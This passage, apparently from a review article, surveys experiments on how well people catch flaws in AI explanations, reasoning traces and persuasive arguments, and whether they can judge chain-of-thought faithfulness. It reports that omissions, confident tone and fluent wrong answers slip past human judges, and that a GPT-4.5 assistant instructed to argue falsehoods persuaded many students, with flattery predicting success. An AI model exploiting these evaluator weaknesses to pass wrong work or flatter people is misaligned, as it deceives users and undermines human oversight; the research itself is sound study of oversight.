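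A language model checked that each edited explanation had the intended flaw and no other, and two annotators reviewed a sample of 120 edited explanations. The researchers also read all the clean explanations, which had no planted flaw, before editing them. They agreed on 96.6% of these (Cohen's kappa = 0.87), and most of their disagreements were about whether something was missing.

The workers lived in the US and had approval ratings of at least 95%. They saw the image, the description, the explanation and the verdict, and typically took about seven minutes. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

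### What the workers flagged

The table shows the share of workers who reported an error. The overall figures are not exact averages of the other two columns, presumably because the groups differed slightly in size.

| Explanation | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
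| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

Workers flagged explanations with omissions more often than explanations without flaws, so they noticed some of the gaps. But they were much better at noticing contradictions and invented details, which are visible on the page. People grading school mathematics also did worst when a step was missing.

Workers were more likely to report an error when the verdict contradicted the label, even if the explanation was clean. The higher detection rates therefore don't show that a bad verdict made workers better at spotting flaws. Workers flagged contradictions 51 percentage points more often than clean explanations when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it didn't. For omissions, the difference fell from 27 points to 21.

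Some of the 27% who flagged a clean explanation with an unpopular verdict may have had a good reason. If every premise is true and the steps are valid, the conclusion must be true. Someone who is sure the verdict is wrong can therefore infer that the reasoning has a fault, even if they can't find it. In mathematics, researchers can prove such a person mistaken, but here the clean explanation may have rested on a moral premise the worker was entitled to reject.

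### Agreement with the verdict

Workers' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82) and, more weakly and negatively, with reporting an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict, not the quality of the reasoning.

The correlation alone can't establish this, because workers gave both ratings after reading the explanation, and a convincing explanation might have raised both. The random assignment of workers to explanations gives better evidence. Among clean explanations, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't. Among explanations with a matching verdict, a contradiction lowered trust from 4.45 to 3.10, and an omission lowered it to 3.72. The verdict therefore affected trust more than either flaw did, but workers did not ignore the reasoning.

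Reasons may matter even less when people use a model's advice to make up their own minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, either with an argument or as a bare recommendation. Some learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the table shows how many of them said that pushing was right.

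| ChatGPT's advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% |

ChatGPT's recommendation had a large effect, but adding an argument made no significant difference. Participants who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.49). An argument can therefore raise plausibility ratings without changing decisions. The experiment used answers that ChatGPT gave to a single dilemma in December 2022, so it is better evidence about how people use moral advice than about current models.

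### When workers vote

Park and colleagues did not test majority voting, but the majority-vote formula estimates how it would perform if five workers with the study's average rates judged each explanation independently. The table also shows a more cautious rule, which flags an explanation if at least two of the five report an error.

| Explanation | One worker | Majority of five | At least two of five |
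|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 15.5% | 3% | 17% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 65% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 82% | 97% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 78% | 95% |

A majority vote would make the panel better at catching contradictions and invented details, and would nearly eliminate false alarms. But it would catch fewer omissions, because most workers miss them. With eleven workers, the majority would catch only about 23%. These effects are calculated and are not results of the study.

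Workers do worse on explanations whose verdict matches the label. A single worker flagged 31% of the omissions in these, so a majority of five would catch about 18%. A developer who uses crowd verdicts to find bad reasoning behind acceptable conclusions would therefore miss most omissions.

The two-vote rule would catch about twice as many omissions as a majority vote, with roughly the same false-alarm rate as one worker. A majority vote therefore discards useful information in the minority's reports. Whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms depends on how common omissions are and how much work it takes to check a flagged explanation.

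Real panels would probably gain less from either rule than the table suggests, because workers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The study can't show how much less, because the researchers could not measure how often workers agreed. It had 800 explanations and 800 workers, so most explanations had about one judge.

Because each worker judged only one item, workers also had no chance to practise, and the data can't separate a careful worker who missed one subtle flaw from a careless one who would miss most of them. Some workers may have relied on a language model to judge the explanation, since Xu and Malkin flagged many Mechanical Turk participants for using one in 2025. Park and colleagues discarded responses completed in under a minute, but that would not necessarily exclude people who consulted a chatbot.

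### Whether a missing premise is an error

The low detection rate for omissions depends on counting every deleted premise as an error. Ordinary moral arguments often leave out premises. If someone says "He took her phone while she was at the counter, so he did something wrong", few listeners will complain that the speaker never stated that stealing is wrong, because they already accept that premise and can add it themselves.

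An omission is more serious if the missing premise is disputed or unknown. Suppose an explanation of why a woman was wrong to read her teenage son's messages omits the premise that his privacy outweighs her concern for his safety. A reader who agrees with the verdict may supply that premise without noticing, while one who disagrees will see that the main point in dispute is missing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have considered some of the omitted steps "too obvious to mention". Their workers could also see the image and description, which would often have supplied a missing fact.

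The question's wording may have discouraged workers from reporting omissions. An explanation with a missing premise can consist entirely of true statements, so a worker might notice the gap and still answer that there was no "factual or logical error". A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show which error a worker had in mind, and someone who answered "yes" may have objected to a different sentence or just to the verdict.

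Park and colleagues also gave the task to a language model and found that its performance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked a general question about errors, like the one workers answered, the model flagged 31% of omissions. When they defined the three kinds of flaw, it flagged 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it flagged 90% of omissions but also 50% of clean explanations. They did not try these instructions on workers, who might also have found more omissions if told to look for them.

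Research on other kinds of judgment gives some reason to expect this. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, argue that people rarely consider what information they lack, and so assume they have enough. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that alerting people to missing information can help. The language model's results suggest that such alerts could also produce many false alarms, so a study of them would need to include clean explanations.

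### Confident and emotional wording

Park and colleagues also tested whether workers were less likely to notice flaws in a confident explanation. GPT-4 rewrote the explanations in three tones without changing their content. The confident version used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", the hedged version "might" and "perhaps", and the neutral version "likely" and "suggests". The versions differed in length by 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

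| Tone | Reported an error, verdict matched the label | Reported an error, verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |

Workers reported fewer errors in confident explanations, while hedging made little difference. The paper describes these figures as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but they match the rates for each flaw only if clean explanations are included, so some of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. When the verdict matched the label, though, workers hardly ever flagged clean explanations, so fewer false alarms can't explain most of that drop. Confidence also lowered detection for each kind of flaw, by up to 10 points for omissions.

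The size of the effect is uncertain. If the three tones had equal numbers of workers, the average drop from neutral to confident was about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Tone had almost no effect on trust or agreement. When the verdict matched the label, average trust was 3.58 for neutral explanations and 3.54 for confident ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct. Park and colleagues found a narrower effect. Their workers didn't trust confident explanations more, but they were less likely to say that something was wrong with those explanations.

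Emotional wording can have a similar effect. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short arguments containing fallacies, which are common patterns of bad reasoning, and had language models write 800 versions that were more emotional. The models used loaded words, vivid imagery or personal stories. For example, one model changed "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist". Three Prolific workers then classified each argument as one of five kinds of fallacy or none of them.

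By pooled verdict, the workers identified 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, but only about 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions, where their average F1 score across the categories was about 0.48, compared with 0.563 for the originals. Like confident wording, emotional wording had little effect on how convincing people found the arguments.

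Some of this drop may have come from the rewriting itself. In an earlier check that included weaker models and one method the researchers later abandoned, the models preserved the original fallacy in 89% of cases. Because all the arguments were fallacious, the experiment also could not measure how often workers saw fallacies in sound arguments. Workers who expected fallacies could score well by rarely answering "none", so the 91% is not comparable with the much lower detection rates in the moral scenarios.

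### Who seems to have written the argument

A reader's opinion of an argument may also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 505 US participants on Prolific. After a brief introduction to logical fallacies, each participant read 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy. One of the fallacious comments argued that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because this tradition had saved many lives. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

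The comments covered fairly neutral subjects such as digital rights, culture and the environment. People had written all of them with AI assistance, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four labels or to none.

| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
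| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

Participants rated fallacious comments almost one point higher when the label named a human as the main author than when there was no label. The label hardly affected ratings of sound comments. Participants were about equally confident in their ratings under every label, so their confidence didn't reveal this effect.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise an argument less when they believe a person wrote it. Participants who saw either of the two labels naming a human as the main author did finish faster, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Or they may have read those comments more charitably, supplying missing premises that they would not have supplied for a machine.

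The label "AI with human assistance" confused some participants, and only 67.3% of those who saw it could identify it afterwards. The effect on fallacious comments remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had misidentified their label. But the effect is surprisingly large for such a simple label, especially since earlier studies of source labels had mixed results, so it needs replication.

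If this finding holds, it matters most for studies that compare human and model reasoning, where labelling the authors could make readers more lenient towards flaws in the human arguments. Ordinary evaluations of model output may be less affected, because participants who believed that an AI had written the comments were almost as critical of fallacies as those who saw no label.

Three language models that rated the same comments showed no clear bias from the labels, but they were not consistently better than the human participants at separating sound comments from fallacious ones. Without a label, the difference between their ratings of the two was 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all below the human participants' 1.47.

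Of the eight kinds of fallacy in the study, participants were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisation, which draws a conclusion from too few cases, and false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others. Both are flawed largely because of what they leave out. Participants rated slippery-slope arguments, which spell out an unlikely chain of events, lower. This fits the low rate at which people detect omissions in moral explanations, although the experiment was not designed to compare missing content with visible mistakes.

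## Accepting or rejecting answers the judge cannot check

Someone grading school mathematics can redo the arithmetic, and someone reading a moral argument usually has their own view. With harder material, readers may be unable to check an answer, and the explanation may be their only evidence. Explanations help these readers if the ones for wrong answers look worse than the ones for right answers. If both look equally good, readers may just accept more right and wrong answers.

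### Earlier experiments

Two studies found signs of this problem before reasoning traces were common. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 workers remained in each condition after screening. An AI system suggested an answer and displayed its confidence, and some workers also saw an explanation. The system was about as accurate as the workers, so workers could do much better than the system only by noticing its mistakes.

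Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews and logic questions, workers who saw an explanation of the suggested answer did better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. Flaws in the logic explanations were especially hard to spot because one of the researchers had written an equally polished argument for every wrong option. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the system's mistakes by 5 points. Most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers therefore learned to rely on the system less.

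Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 Prolific workers to check factual claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game whose players wrote them from Wikipedia and tried to fool the reader. Each worker judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. ChatGPT based its explanations on ten Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

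| What workers saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The passages raised it to 73% but took workers two and a half times as long. When ChatGPT was wrong (last column), workers who saw its explanations agreed with it about two times in three, and accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. With only 16 workers per condition, that drop has a margin of error of about 17 points, but 35% is clearly worse than guessing.

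### Problems from an entrance exam

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested newer kinds of explanation on harder problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The judges were high-school graduates on Prolific, who were likely to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each judge saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

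One problem asks for the value of

$$I = \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and offers four options. The solution depends on a trick. Replacing *x* with −*x* leaves the top of the fraction unchanged and turns the bottom into $1+e^{-x}$. Since $1/(1+e^x)$ and $1/(1+e^{-x})$ always add up to 1, adding the two versions of the integral removes the awkward denominator. What remains is twice the value of *I*, and routine calculus gives $I = \pi^2/4 - 2$.

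The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- **Answer only:** participants saw the problem and R1's answer.
- **Full trace:** they also saw R1's reasoning trace. For the integral, this is a long text that derives the trick, asks whether it always holds and derives it again.
- **Summary:** they saw a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 250 words.
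- **One-sided explanation:** they saw an argument for the answer by another model, DeepSeek V3. Its instructions were to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- **Two-sided explanation:** they saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. For the integral, the reasons against were only slips that someone could make, such as a wrong sign in a later step.

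The study's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. If participants accept a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, and there are equal numbers of each, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

False trust differs from the false positive rate, which is *b* alone. It can fall because people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

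| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw traces were as good at separating right answers from wrong as those who saw two-sided explanations. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, and that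 only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

False trust was highest for the answer alone, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Yet they also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

Participants judged answers somewhat better with every kind of explanation, but they still accepted about half of the wrong ones. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, while traces and one-sided explanations mainly raised acceptance of right answers.

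### What 25 people per condition can show

Even that conclusion is tentative. Each acceptance rate in the table comes from only 96 to 100 verdicts. If every verdict were independent, the margins of error would be as follows:

| Change from the answer alone | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation, right answers accepted | +13.6 points | ±13 |
| One-sided explanation, wrong answers accepted | +3.8 points | ±14 |
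| Two-sided explanation, wrong answers accepted | −7.3 points | ±14 |
| Two-sided explanation, difference between right and wrong | +14.6 points | ±20 |

Only the first of these changes is larger than its margin, and only slightly. The true margins are probably wider, because each participant gave four of the verdicts behind each rate. All participants also saw the same four problems among their eight, so half of the verdicts on wrong answers concern the same two answers. An unusually persuasive explanation for one of those two could noticeably change the result for that condition.

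A study would need more than 700 verdicts on wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point fall in how often participants accept wrong answers. If each participant gave four of these verdicts, that would take about 180 people instead of 25.

### Arguments for and against

Together, the two studies make a stronger case for two-sided explanations than either does alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, Si and colleagues' workers were right 56% of the time with arguments on both sides and 35% with a single explanation, a statistically significant difference. Palod and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. In both studies, people were also less willing to accept right answers when they saw both sides.

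As with highlights, whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. In Si and colleagues' study, showing both sides cost 14 points of accuracy when the model was right and gained 21 when it was wrong. If the model is right with probability *q*, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if

$$14q < 21(1-q)$$

which means that *q* must be below 60%. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' one-sided and two-sided explanations gives about 64%. These thresholds are rough, since both studies were small and people may become more trusting when a model is usually right. They also count both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose, two-sided explanations could be worth showing even with a more accurate model.

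Si and colleagues asked workers how they had reached their verdicts. With two-sided explanations, workers most often said they had compared the strength of the arguments (41.8%). In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments pointed to the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other side.

Comparing arguments does not help much if they differ on a fact the reader doesn't know. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. ChatGPT gave his rank as third when arguing for the claim and as fifth when arguing against it. Fifth is correct, but a reader who doesn't follow baseball has no reason to prefer either number.

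Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the system's two most likely answers, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when they explained only the first. Showing the second explanation only when the system was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either. A debate between models extends the idea of presenting evidence for two answers by letting each side respond to the other.

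### An assistant that has just been wrong four times

Readers who can't check an answer might still learn from experience whether to trust its source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving people an assistant with a known record. Undergraduates first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things.

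In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers counted how often the student switched.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they were unsure about, the assistant persuaded 95% of students if it had been right four times and 61% if it had been wrong four times. The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the right answers. The third had 420 students, only some of whom learned the answers. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly with high confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

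| Student's view of the last question | Learned the right answers along the way | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% comes from only 37 students and has a margin of error of about 16 points. The assistant was also arguing for the right answer in about half of these last conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often it persuaded people of something false. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, because the students had little confidence in their first answers. The record did make a difference, but many students still followed the assistant after just seeing it fail four times.

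Students who never learned the right answers were no less likely to follow the assistant after four wrong answers than after four right ones. The conversations alone were not enough to show them that the assistant was unreliable. This matters for crowdwork because developers who ask people to judge answers often have no known correct answers to show them afterwards.

### Familiarity with the problem

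The last two rows of that table suggest that people resist bad arguments better when they already have a firm and correct view. To check this, Jones and colleagues took all their experiments and pooled the conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and its record could not show whether it was right. When participants were 50% confident in their own answer, the assistant persuaded them about equally often whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. When they were 90% confident, its success rate was about 17 points higher when it argued for the truth, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade.

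Palod and colleagues asked participants about each problem before showing them R1's answer. The table gives the accuracy of their verdicts.

| Participant's response | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
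| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Without an explanation, participants who said they knew the answer judged well, and everyone else did no better than guessing. Knowledge may not be the only reason for this difference, because those who said they knew the answer also had to choose one before seeing R1's. Committing to an answer may make people less willing to accept a different one.

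The researchers recommend two-sided explanations for people who don't know how to solve a problem. But among participants who said they could not solve it, those who saw full traces had slightly higher accuracy and lower false trust than those who saw two-sided explanations. The differences between kinds of explanation are too small to show which works better. Some groups may also have been tiny. For example, 8 correct verdicts out of 13 would give an accuracy of 61.5%.

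Professional experience also offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and Prolific participants made tutoring decisions with help from an AI system. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. When the wrong suggestion came with written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. The reasoning may have cancelled out the tutors' advantage, but a non-significant result can't establish that.

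Arguments can also sway people on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Prolific workers rated the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The source datasets marked half of the answers as correct and half as wrong. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. Workers saw the argument for, the argument against, or both, and the researchers collected five ratings of each version, 3,000 in all. They compared these with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument.

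| Argument shown | Change for correct answers | Change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

Each cell gives results for two datasets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. One question is where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The argument for it is that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it is that many people share one.

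Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less so. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious can raise doubts, since people don't usually defend what nobody questions. Or the new workers may have avoided the ends of the scale more than the earlier ones did, which would also pull high ratings down and low ratings up. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't depend on the earlier ratings. Ratings were between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with an argument for the answer than with one against it, depending on the dataset and the answer.

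### Why a fluent explanation convinces

A reader who can't check an answer has to use other signs that its author knows the subject, such as fluency, detail and confidence. This is often sensible. Suppose a student can give a fluent explanation for 80% of their right answers but only 20% of their wrong ones. A teacher can use the ratio of these two figures to update the odds that an answer is right:

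$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If the odds that an answer is right were even before, a fluent explanation raises them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Suppose a language model explains 98% of its right answers fluently and 95% of its wrong ones. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 51%, so a reader who trusts the model's fluent explanations as much as the student's will be far too confident.

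The reasons workers gave in Si and colleagues' study fit this account. Many said ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Workers also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests that most wrong explanations didn't make them suspicious.

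Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe a similar pattern among people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused separate criteria such as correctness and relevance. But the researchers changed the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the study can't show that density alone caused the change.

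Jones and colleagues' third experiment gives better evidence that the content of an argument matters. They randomly assigned some students to receive only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument to ChatGPT's moral advice made no significant difference. Perhaps people want reasons more when they believe a question has a right answer. However, the assistant in a conversation can also respond to objections, while ChatGPT's advice was fixed.

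It is less clear which features of a conversation persuade people. In Jones and colleagues' data, assistants that used mathematics were not significantly more successful at persuading people, and those that appealed to authority were less successful. Flattery was the best predictor of success, which is a concern if training models to win approval also teaches them to flatter. These are correlations, because the assistants chose their own tactics and may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

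In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their verdicts were right 55.8% of the time. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. Finding a trace helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. However, participants gave this rating after their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

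Readers have some better clues than fluency. When Si and colleagues' workers rejected a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7%). In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man had died and been buried, then listed facts that confirmed it. Some wrong answers are also hard to defend for long. GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5. The right answer is day 9, and the model gave up its position in 54% of these conversations.

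A reader may also be able to check an answer without knowing how to solve the problem. In the entrance-exam integral, a graph shows that the curve never rises above 0.55. The interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area under the curve must be less than 2, and only one of the four options is that small. A reader who thinks of this can confirm R1's answer without following its reasoning.

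## Telling which steps a model relied on

Some researchers ask people to judge how a model reached its answer by reading its reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), human labellers read a question, a model's reasoning trace and its final answer, then judge whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. The instructions list gaps, contradictions and missing steps as possible signs of an unfaithful trace. But a model may have relied on flawed reasoning, so a trace with these flaws may still be faithful.

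### The case against judging faithfulness by eye

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should not use such judgments to measure faithfulness. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they have nothing to check the explanation against and can only judge whether it is plausible. Human gold labels have the same problem, because they reflect how people think a model should reason.

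Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions also doesn't show which steps the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but none of the highlights would show how the system reached an answer.

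Readers can rule out faithfulness more easily than they can confirm it. If a trace concludes that the answer is B and the model then answers C, a reader can tell that something other than the stated conclusion decided the answer. A trace that leads to the model's answer is much less informative, because the model could have written the same trace without relying on it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds an ethical objection. People sometimes give explanations to persuade, and a developer who makes a model's explanations more plausible may make them more persuasive even when the model is wrong.

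### Removing one sentence at a time

To test people's judgments, researchers need to establish what influenced the model without relying on human opinion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this by experiment in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school word problems from GSM8K, all of which both models had solved.

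The researchers split each trace into sentences and chose one as the target. They deleted a single earlier sentence, kept the question and the other sentences before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original target, they concluded that the target depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, the target depends on an earlier sentence *c* if

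$$\text{next}(Q, T) \neq \text{next}(Q, T_{-c})$$

Here "next" is the sentence the model writes next, *Q* is the question, *T* is the trace up to the target, and $T_{-c}$ is *T* without sentence *c*. The sign ≠ means that the sentences differ in meaning, not just in wording.

The models always output the most likely next word, so random variation could not explain a change. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, from 0 to 10. The researchers treated ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

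This method can't test the sentence immediately before the target, because deleting it would return the model to the point where it wrote that sentence, and the model would write it again.

In a simplified example from the paper, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the reader has to choose which of four earlier sentences it depended on.

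| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The target sentence repeats the length of each sprint, which appears in both sentence B and the question. The model could therefore still find the length if B were missing, even though B looks like the obvious choice. The reader gets a hint that, without the correct sentence, the model would have begun "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The reader has to work out which deletion would cause that change, and even a sentence that gives no information about James could be the answer.

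### How well people did

Eighty Prolific workers answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question had one correct option, and a hint showed how the target would begin without that sentence. The workers all had at least a bachelor's degree, spoke English as their first language and had approval ratings of at least 99%. They earned about £11 for an hour's work, plus £2 if they scored in the top half and another £3 if they reached the top quarter.

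On average, participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. If 80 people had guessed every answer, the best of them would typically have scored about 40%, so a few participants may have had some ability to identify the right sentence.

Participants' backgrounds made no measurable difference to their scores. Those with a STEM degree averaged 28%, and those with other degrees 30%. People familiar with reasoning traces averaged 29%, and those who weren't averaged 30%, though there were only 12 of them. How often people used AI tools was also unrelated to their scores.

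Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Participants became much faster during the session without becoming less accurate, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

The only clear difference was between the two models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 figure is further below the guessing rate than chance differences between participants would explain, so something in its traces was leading people to the wrong sentences. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, and Levy and colleagues' statistical tests did not account for the choice of questions, so a different set could shrink the gap or even reverse it.

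### Agreement on the wrong sentence

Participants often agreed with one another. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, which would be extremely unlikely if they were guessing. But the popular option was correct on only 40% of those questions, or 10 out of 25. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 42%.)

The popular choice was still right more often than a typical individual, but stronger agreement didn't make it more reliable. It was again right 40% of the time when the researchers included questions where only 30% of participants had agreed. A developer who used the popular choice as a gold label would therefore have mislabelled most of these questions.

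The table shows three questions on which at least half of the participants chose the same wrong sentence.

| Target sentence | Popular choice | Sentence whose removal changed the target |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | An earlier statement that a 100% increase doubles the value | A statement that repairs raised a house's value by 150% |
| A statement that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20 | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
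| "Wait, is that right?" | A calculation of the price of a discounted glass | "Okay, let's see." |

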